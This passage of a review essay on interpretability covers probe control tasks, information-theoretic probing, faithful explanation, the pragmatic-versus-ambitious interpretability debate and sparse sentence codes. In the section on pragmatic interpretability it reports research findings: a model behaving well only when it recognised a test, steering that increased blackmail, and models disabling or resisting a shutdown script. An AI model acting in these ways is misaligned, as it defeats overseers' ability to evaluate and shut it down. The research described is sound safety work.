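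The filtering was imperfect, since the rules for labelling tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89 percent of the time. But the team also ran an artificial version that ruled out this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. The team inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe predicted from the network's vectors whether a string contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task equally well and encoded less about the *c*, so spare capacity may be part of the reason the network encoded it.

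These networks were older than transformers, and each learned a single narrow task. Almost any property of a sentence is of some use to a language model, because the model has to predict all kinds of text. The objection then applies to the particular output that someone wants to explain. For example, tense may affect which verb comes next but have nothing to do with the answer "Paris".

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, renewed the objection with two-layer transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was. Removing the directions the probe used hardly affected accuracy, but blocking attention to the matching bracket destroyed accuracy. The team also found that these directions help compute the attention pattern, so calling them unused would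 be too strong.

A property can also matter in places where a probe hardly finds it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for patches containing an object affect the answer, although a linear probe reads the total from them poorly. A patch can add one object to the total without containing the total. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in language models, a word's identity may keep its influence in layers where a linear probe recovers it less well. Whether a probe can read a property is therefore not a reliable sign of whether that property matters.

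### Probes that learn the property themselves

A probe is also a trained model, so its accuracy depends partly on what it learns from its own labelled examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorize that "walk" is a verb. The probe would then only need to recognize the word in the vector, so its success wouldn't show whether the language model had computed the word's role in the sentence.

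*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "walk" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these random tags. Because no language model could have learned the tags, the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

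They applied the method to ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at real parts of speech, but 21.6 points better at random tags. It can memorize so much that its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. The problem was worse on a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on that task and 93.0 percent on its control, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably increase selectivity.

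Selectivity can also change the interpretation of an earlier result. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make the word easier to identify, rather than represent parts of speech better. The linear probe also reached 96.3 percent on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so a high score on this task doesn't require trained layers above those vectors.

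The control is informative because all occurrences of a word share a random label. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new text, and any probe that worked at all on the real task would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that still recommends the method, leaves out this detail and describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs.

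Some researchers doubt that selectivity is the right measure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favors ones that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 percent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

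Ravichander and colleagues kept the words that carry the probed property from appearing in both the training and the test data, so memorized words cannot explain their results. Researchers can also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut and removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls. On average, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure was 0.28 higher than the control's for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does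 not explain how well these probes predict success.

### A vector contains no more than the sentence does

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more radical argument, which applies even to a perfect probe. Let $T$ be a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, and let $R$ be the model's representation. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of the information the representation carries about the property. On this view, one should use the best probe, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property.

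Now let $S$ be the sentence. The representation is a function of the sentence, and no computation can add information about $T$ that its input lacked:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

If no two sentences have the same representation, one could also recover the sentence from the representation, and the same rule gives

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;R).$$

So the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. They set aside the limited precision of computers.

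The proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, provided that different sentences get different vectors. It even holds for an arbitrary numbering of all English sentences. If "love is blind" is sentence 48,213, the number determines the sentence, and the sentence determines that "love" is a noun. The number therefore contains the sentence's grammar, but nobody would say that the numbering understands syntax. If "the representation contains $X$" means only that the representation determines $X$, we learn nothing about the network from the claim.

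In its experiments, the team compared multilingual BERT, a transformer that computes a vector for each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39, so context removed a further 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText. In theory this is impossible, since BERT's vectors also determine which word it is. The team attributes the result to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. Real probes measure only the information they can learn to extract, which is less than the vector contains.

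This leads to the obvious reply, that what matters is how *easy* the information is to extract. The later layers of a network are not perfect probes either, and can use only what their own computations can get at. Suppose that $x$ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and that $y$ is −1 if the word "not" comes before it and 1 if not. The sentiment of the phrase is then the product $xy$. No linear probe on $(x, y)$ gets all four phrases right. Add a layer with two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - y)$:

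| Phrase | $(x, y)$ | $(h_1, h_2)$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| not good | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| bad | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| not bad | (−1, −1) | (0, 2) | 1 |

A weighted sum now gives the sentiment exactly. The layer has lost information, because "not good" and "bad" have become the same vector, but a later layer that can only take weighted sums can now use the sentiment, which it could not do before. When a simple probe fails at one layer and succeeds at the next, the change reflects something the network did.

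Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply and urge researchers to define ease of extraction precisely, which is hard. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a single hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, since one can game either measure alone. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that traces the success of linear probes to constraints in the model's architecture. If a theory of this kind is right, linear readability is related to how the network itself passes information along.

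### Knowing the parts without knowing the computation

Even when a property is easy to read and the model uses it, the reader may not know what the model does with it. The network in the last table effectively multiplies $x$ and $y$. Another network might add them, which gives 2 for "good", 0 for "not good" and for "bad", and −2 for "not bad". "Not bad" is positive in the first network and the most negative of the four phrases in the second. Yet both networks use both inputs to this step, and the inputs have the same accurate names, so a list of the active features would be identical for the two.

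A list of active features also omits how they fit together. The features "dog", "man" and "bites" are active for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ordinary probing finds concepts such as "cat" rather than propositions such as "the cat sat on the mat". Researchers can train probes for whole propositions, but they need a separate probe for each one.

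People may be satisfied with such a list anyway. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why that is a problem. It calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other, as in the film review example, where citing "10 out of 10" is plausible but unfaithful. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who relies on a model that predicts reoffending, because the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

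An explanation that helps people may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

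Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This counts against much of the evidence in the previous section. Word intrusion scores, for example, show that people can find a theme in a dimension's top words, which is evidence that a label is plausible but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a model is designed to be readable, the claim that it is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, because many researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on it.

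What would it take for a reading to explain something? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- it carries information about the property, so that a probe can succeed;
- the system uses this information to perform its task, so that reducing it, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse;
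- it can be wrong about the property on a particular input.

Her example for the last condition is a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word. To test it, the researcher would shift the activation towards "noun", change nothing else, and see whether the classification improves. An ordinary probing experiment handles such cases badly because it scores the probe against the correct tags. It would count an output of "verb" as an error here, even though the probe may have read BERT correctly.

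Harding also treats ease of extraction as relative to the rest of the model. A probe stands in for the rest of the model, so it should resemble what the rest of the model could compute. If only a linear layer follows, the probe should be linear. She leaves open how to choose probes in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also holds that a representation's function depends partly on the parts of the system that use it.

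Philosophers disagree about Harding's last condition, misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. This disagreement should not weaken the critics' case, since both accounts require knowing more than what an activation encodes. Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory, not a definition.

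### What a defender of readable representations can concede

Defenders can stop assuming that an active feature affected the output. They don't need that assumption in the two-unit classifier of film reviews, because multiplying each unit's activation by its weight shows which unit is unused. In a deep network, they would have to treat each feature's name as a hypothesis about how the network uses it, and test that hypothesis by intervening. Templeton and colleagues already did this when they forced the addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to be active on a function that multiplies.

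They can also accept that it is easy for a representation merely to contain information. The linear representation hypothesis is about form, since it holds that a network represents features as directions, and the proof by Pimentel and colleagues does not address form. For example, giving every sentence its own arbitrary number preserves all the information about its grammar, but the numbers have no direction that represents nouns.

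The point about computation requires a larger concession. Named features are not an algorithm, so we have to drop the claim that they show *why* the model gave its output. But any account of the algorithm needs variables, and someone has to find them. Nobody could test the explanation of BERT's mistake about "waltzes" without first finding where BERT encodes parts of speech. In the example of the two networks, a person who knows that the entries stand for tone and negation can tell addition from multiplication by trying the phrase "not bad". Without the names, it would be much harder to know what to try.

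Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness gives the defenders some help. They think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must go wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and to say for which tasks and inputs it is good enough. A defender can then claim that certain features explain a model's verdicts on short film reviews without claiming that they explain its answers to factual questions.

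Defenders must maintain, however, that the features' names depend on what the network computes. If we could get equally readable features from any network, whatever it did, reading them would not even be a first step towards explaining this one.

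## The case for judging partial readings by their use

Both sides so far want to explain models, but they disagree about how much a reading contributes to an explanation. Other researchers doubt that anyone will ever completely explain a large model. They would judge a partial reading by whether it helps with a task that someone unfamiliar with features or latents would understand, such as removing an unwanted behavior from a model or predicting when the model will fail. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind set out this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

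### Why one team gave up on complete explanations

The Google DeepMind team had aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, and it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of getting a readable version of any activation. It measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody knew how to interpret a lower but nonzero error, or how low it would have to be. The team learned more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. It had expected, for instance, that a classifier using a few readable latents would hold up better on unfamiliar text, and this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as latents that seem to track whether the model knows anything about the person or thing named in the text. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to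 study should collect examples of it instead.

Another obstacle was that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Much of what people now worry about in models also happens over long stretches of reasoning and tool use rather than in the prediction of a single token. The team suspects that a network has some orderly structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the field's successes have come from the orderly part.

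Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracks being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internals. But if the direction also carries something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the increase. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but says that researchers have to check for it. Checking requires some knowledge of what the direction represents, so even this use of a partial reading depends on the reading being roughly right.

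### Proxy tasks

The team's ultimate goal is for AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to turn out well for the world. Because nobody can run experiments on future systems, the team picks an intermediate goal, called a North Star, and then a proxy task measurable on a current model. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently under test, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success at it would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal. The team considers lowering reconstruction error a poor proxy because it does not clearly serve any goal.

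People who optimize a proxy too hard can stop making progress on the goal. A Google DeepMind team imagines a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Suppose that 90 percent of the lies in a benchmark contain such an admission, but only 5 percent of the lies people need to catch do. The detector would then score 90 percent on the benchmark and miss 95 percent of the lies that matter. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could stop tracking the goal, and to replace it when it does.

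A proxy task can also be a prediction. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team distrusts evidence that makes sense only within interpretability. It gives more weight to the finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than to a latent that seems to represent being tested, judging by the texts that activate it most. By this standard, word intrusion scores count for very little, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about plausible explanations supports the same conclusion.

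### Simple methods first, and some room for curiosity

The team advises people to try prompts, probes, steering and the model's own written reasoning before more elaborate methods. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a terminal after being warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looks like self-preservation, but when the researchers read its reasoning, the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took priority, it always complied, so they stopped there without examining any vectors. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some Codex models, which specialize in programming, occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

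Researchers may also start without a task, as long as they set a deadline, often two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they found. In one project, they compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". Once someone supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at reconsidering its work, so perhaps the training had mostly taught the model *when* to reconsider. After forming this hypothesis, the researchers thought of a task to test it. They let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

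Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies less on tasks. Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. One of his projects began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers worked for a month or two before finding a direction that seemed to correspond to it. Google DeepMind calls the team unusually successful, but attributes that partly to the team's early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

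### The case for understanding everything

Within the week, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger, by contrast, shows programmers at once that their assumptions are wrong. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is well-behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

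Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who fix software by toggling settings until it works cannot tell when the fix will fail. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao also thinks that ambitious research has good measures of its own. One is to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations of its features, and see how much the model's performance drops. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit (the parts thought to produce a behaviour) and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and tighten them.

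Researchers have made progress on the weaker ones. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and the analysis did not cover the feedforward blocks. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They used new models trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison favours the newer result. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits.

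A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" means. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, that person must hold all the detail the model has absorbed from the world. If it means that someone can answer a single question given unlimited time, they must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires all the detail. If good but fallible arguments are enough, the commenter sees little difference between full understanding and what the pragmatic approach seeks. The commenter still wants ambitious work to continue because it may be more likely to apply to very different systems. Google DeepMind also calls ambitious work one bet among several, but would judge it by results on tasks and not by approximation error.

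*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends the ambitious approach to people who want a guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, and the pragmatic one to people who want safety measures soon. But such a guarantee requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere, so partial understanding is least useful for this purpose, even though complete understanding would be most valuable for it. Much then depends on how much time people think they have. Nanda's team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it particularly values work that produces results in that time.

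### What task scores reward

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then outperform methods that skip that work. The research that survives is whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. For example, a prompt might stop an unwanted behavior in 85 percent of cases and an intervention on a feature might stop it in only 80 percent, but the intervention also reveals that this behavior and another one have the same cause. Researchers who go by the score will drop the intervention and may never follow up the discovery. Yogesh thinks that people should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

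Others object to choosing research by its foreseeable uses. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had them. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) responded to Nanda with a story about Venetian glassmakers. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say Bau defends curiosity on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

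Nanda's team answers the first objection by holding new methods and new understanding to different standards. A new method has to be compared with simpler ones, while a claim to understand something only has to yield a non-trivial prediction that comes true. In the example of the two habits, the researchers could predict that removing the shared cause would change both habits. If they were right, the discovery would count even though the prompt scored better. Reviewers and employers may not apply the softer standard, however.

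The team's answer on curiosity-driven research is weaker. The team grants that such research may produce the most important insights, acknowledges that its members disagree about how much to prioritize it, and wants part of the field to pursue it. It predicts that too many researchers will choose this work because they enjoy it, but it offers no data for this and finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. A two-week deadline, even with an extension, also disfavors ideas that take years to show their value.

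### How interpretability research has influenced NLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of how much the field of NLP gets out of this research. They collected the papers published at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023. They then added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384, and used a classifier to sort the added papers into subfields. They also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability and analysis, and coded the themes of several hundred influential papers.

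A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among survey respondents who worked in other areas, 60 percent had got research ideas from interpretability, and 65 percent had changed their view of what models can and cannot do. Most respondents thought that progress in the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability research. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they know the average paper while outsiders know only the best ones.

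Mosbach and colleagues then looked at 456 papers from other subfields that the search engine Semantic Scholar rates as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over 33 percent of them proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability work, and the team concluded that such papers cite interpretability findings without being driven by them. Similarly, 72 percent of survey respondents called interpretability very important for work on bias, while 31 percent called it unimportant for engineering large language models.

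These figures cover much more than readable representations. The team counted any work that aims to deepen understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. Its examples of influence include datasets that measure stereotypes in models, which people can use without looking at activations. But over a third of the papers that respondents named as influences on their own work analyse representations. The citation data also leave out the big machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much research on model internals appears.

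When the team asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified picture, and the next most common complaints were about usefulness. Both the ambitious and the pragmatic criticism therefore had supporters in 2024. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the idea of measuring impact at all.

### From influence to action

Orgad and colleagues, who include two members of the 2024 team, read that team's results less favourably, as showing a mostly conceptual impact. The 2024 paper reports that other researchers cite influential interpretability papers mainly as background, but it also presents the new methods as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not improve models. Orgad and colleagues ask whether a finding leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, how precisely a paper describes the action,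 and whether anyone has tested it, preferably against prompting and fine-tuning. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable.

Some findings have led to action. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists many papers that locate a neuron or an SAE latent and then intervene on it. Many people have therefore tried this, but the list doesn't establish how often it worked better than a prompt.

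Even strong influence is poor evidence that anyone understands a model, because researchers can build on a mistaken idea and ignore a correct one. The influential contributions that Mosbach and colleagues found include metaphors, such as the idea that feedforward layers are memories that match a key and return a value. This metaphor could inspire a good method for editing facts even if it misdescribed the network. Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not the method of analysis. This is true if the finding predicted the success and rival accounts did not. But the better state space models, for example, show mainly that a language model benefits from being able to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers still have to intervene on a particular transformer to find out whether its induction heads do this.

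## How much information a sparse code loses

Anyone who uses a reading to explain or fix a model needs to know what the reading leaves out. A sparse code leaves out information by design, because most of its entries must be zero. One can calculate how much information such a code can hold.

### The capacity of a sparse code

Suppose a code has 2,000 entries and exactly 15 of them are active. The number of ways to choose the 15 is a binomial coefficient, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) that the choice can convey:

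$$\log_2 \binom{2000}{15} \approx 124, \qquad \log_2 \binom{2000}{100} \approx 568.$$

Specifying an arbitrary word from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes $\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14.3$ bits. The choice of 15 active entries could therefore specify eight arbitrary words in order, and the choice of 100 could specify 39.

Each active entry also has a value, called a coefficient, which carries additional information. If a decoder can distinguish 16 levels of each coefficient, every active entry contributes another 4 bits, or 60 bits for 15 entries. Computers usually store a coefficient in 32 bits, but a decoder could use all of them only if its output changed with the coefficient's seventh digit.

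Real sentences need fewer bits than arbitrary strings of words. The caption "a room with blue walls and a white sink and door" has 11 words, which would take 157 bits if any word could follow any other. But after "a room with blue", the word "walls" is far more likely than most other words. If each word were as hard to guess as one of 32 equally likely words, it would take 5 bits, and the whole caption would take 55.

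So 15 active entries can, in principle, hold enough information to specify a short sentence, but a readable code cannot use all of that capacity. To convey the full 124 bits, every combination of 15 entries would have to stand for a different sentence. If one entry means "water" and another means "begins with *there is a*", many combinations will never occur, and similar sentences will have similar codes. The shortest code is an arbitrary numbering of sentences like the one described earlier, which needs only 20 bits for a collection of 600,000 but is unreadable.

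### Sparse codes for whole sentences

In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) extended the work on sparse word vectors to sentences, using an autoencoder made of two recurrent networks. The encoder turns a sentence into one vector, and the decoder is trained to reproduce the sentence from that vector. They trained these autoencoders separately on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and more than 600,000 photo captions, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

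One method, k-SVD, applies sparse coding after a dense autoencoder has been trained, turning its 500-entry vectors into codes of 2,000 entries with at most $k$ active. The k-Sparse model instead trains the whole network with a layer between the encoder and the decoder that keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

Sparsemax also acts during training, but it lets the number of active entries vary from sentence to sentence. It subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining entries add up to 1. It turns (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) into (0.65, 0.35, 0). The entries are first divided by a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, and a lower temperature gives a sparser code. With $\tau = 0.25$, the same vector becomes (1, 0, 0).

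With k-Sparse and Sparsemax, the decoder receives nothing about the sentence except the sparse code, so a complete description of the code includes everything about the sentence that the decoder could use. With k-SVD, as with an SAE on a language model, the code only approximates a vector that the original network uses in full.

To measure readability without paying human judges, the team devised a score based on topic coherence, a measure that researchers use for lists of related words. Let $x_d^{(p)}$ be the sentence with the $p$-th highest value on dimension $d$. The coherence of the dimension is the average similarity of all pairs among its top $n$ sentences:

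$$\mathrm{coh}(d) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{p=1}^{n-1} \sum_{q=p+1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}\big(x_d^{(p)}, x_d^{(q)}\big).$$

With $n = 10$ there are 45 pairs. A model's score is the average over its dimensions. Before comparing sentences, the team removed stop words (very common words such as "a" and "is").

They tried three measures of similarity. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number that occur in either. "A cat laying on a couch" and "a dog laying on a couch" share two words out of four, which gives 0.5, and the result would be the same if the dog were a suitcase. Another measure, the cosine between word counts, has the same blind spot. Word Mover's Distance avoids it by measuring how far the words of one sentence would have to move, in the space of word2vec vectors, to become the words of the other. The team put a minus sign in front of the distance,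 so scores closer to zero mean more coherent dimensions:

| Model | Captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Dense autoencoder, 500 entries | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| k-SVD, k = 100 | −3.08 | −1.99 |
| k-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| k-Sparse, k = 100 | −3.02 | −2.01 |
| k-Sparse, k = 20 | −2.85 | −1.82 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.76 |
| Sparsemax, τ = 10 | −3.25 | −2.01 |

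The paper concludes that sparse methods make the embedding more interpretable, but these results only partly support that. On captions, the sparsest k-SVD and k-Sparse models beat the dense one. On film dialogue, only the k-Sparse models with 20 and 15 active entries beat it, and only the one with 15 does so on the two measures of word overlap. At $k = 100$, both methods score below the dense autoencoder on both datasets. The gains are also modest. According to the team, captions with related subjects usually score between −2.8 and −2.2, and the average dimension of even the best caption model scores just below that range.

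On captions, the sentences with the highest values in a Sparsemax dimension are less alike than random pairs of sentences. The team attributes this to the requirement that the entries of a Sparsemax code add up to 1, so a high value may only mean that few other entries are active. On film dialogue with $\tau = 20$, a dimension's top ten sentences are less coherent (−2.02) than ten random sentences in which it is active (−1.89).

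A dimension that is easy to interpret can also get a low score. The top ten captions on one dimension all begin with "there is a", as in "there is a boy playing with a tie". Its coherence is −3.47, below that of random pairs, because the score ignores stop words such as these and the rest of the captions have nothing in common. Another dimension, which the team could not interpret, scored higher, at −3.12. The team points out this problem and reports that the score otherwise matches its own impressions, but it had no outside judges.

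### What the sentence codes lost

Trifonov and colleagues give examples as their evidence about reconstruction. The k-Sparse model with 15 active entries turned "two cars parked on the sidewalk on the street" into "two buses parked on the curb on the street", and "this is an open box containing four cucumbers" into "this is an open box makes delicious doughnuts". They report that reconstructions get worse as $k$ falls and that k-SVD makes such mistakes less often than the other methods. They conclude that good interpretability is possible without a large penalty. However, they give no table of reconstruction errors, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

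They do give numbers for downstream tasks. These come from the models trained on film dialogue, with a simple classifier, logistic regression, applied to the codes. The last two rows are correlations with human ratings, and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Dense | k-Sparse, k = 100 | k-Sparse, k = 15 | k-SVD, k = 100 | k-SVD, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 66.0 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 60.5 | 62.9 |
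| Film reviews | 59.4 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Subjective or objective | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Opinion polarity | 73.0 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 60.6 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 29.0 | 27.7 | 30.1 | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Question type | 77.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Entailment | 75.5 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| Paraphrase | 67.3 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 61.0 |
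| Relatedness | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Similarity | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The k-Sparse model with 15 active entries did better than the one with 100 on six of the eleven tasks, even though it has less capacity. It also beat the dense model on three of them, all about sentiment. The team takes this as a sign that sparse codes contain features that suit a simple classifier. They may be right, but no other sparse model beat the dense one on any of those three tasks, and the table has no error bars, so a lucky training run could also explain the pattern.

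The k-SVD codes give better reconstructions than the other sparse codes, but they do worse than both k-Sparse codes on nearly every task. As with probes, a simple classifier may fail to extract information that the code contains.

All of these accuracies are low, as the team acknowledges. The dense model classified 59 percent of the film reviews correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The autoencoders were small, and better sentence embeddings might lose more or less when made sparse.

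Trifonov and colleagues begin their conclusion by stating that being able to understand a network's intermediate representation increases understanding of the model. They assume this and don't test it in their experiments. A test would have been easy, since the k-Sparse decoder works from the sparse code alone. For example, one dimension is active on captions in which something is "laying" on something else. The team could have set that dimension to zero and checked whether the decoder stopped writing about cats on couches. They could also have shown people the active dimensions and asked them to guess which words the decoder would get wrong.

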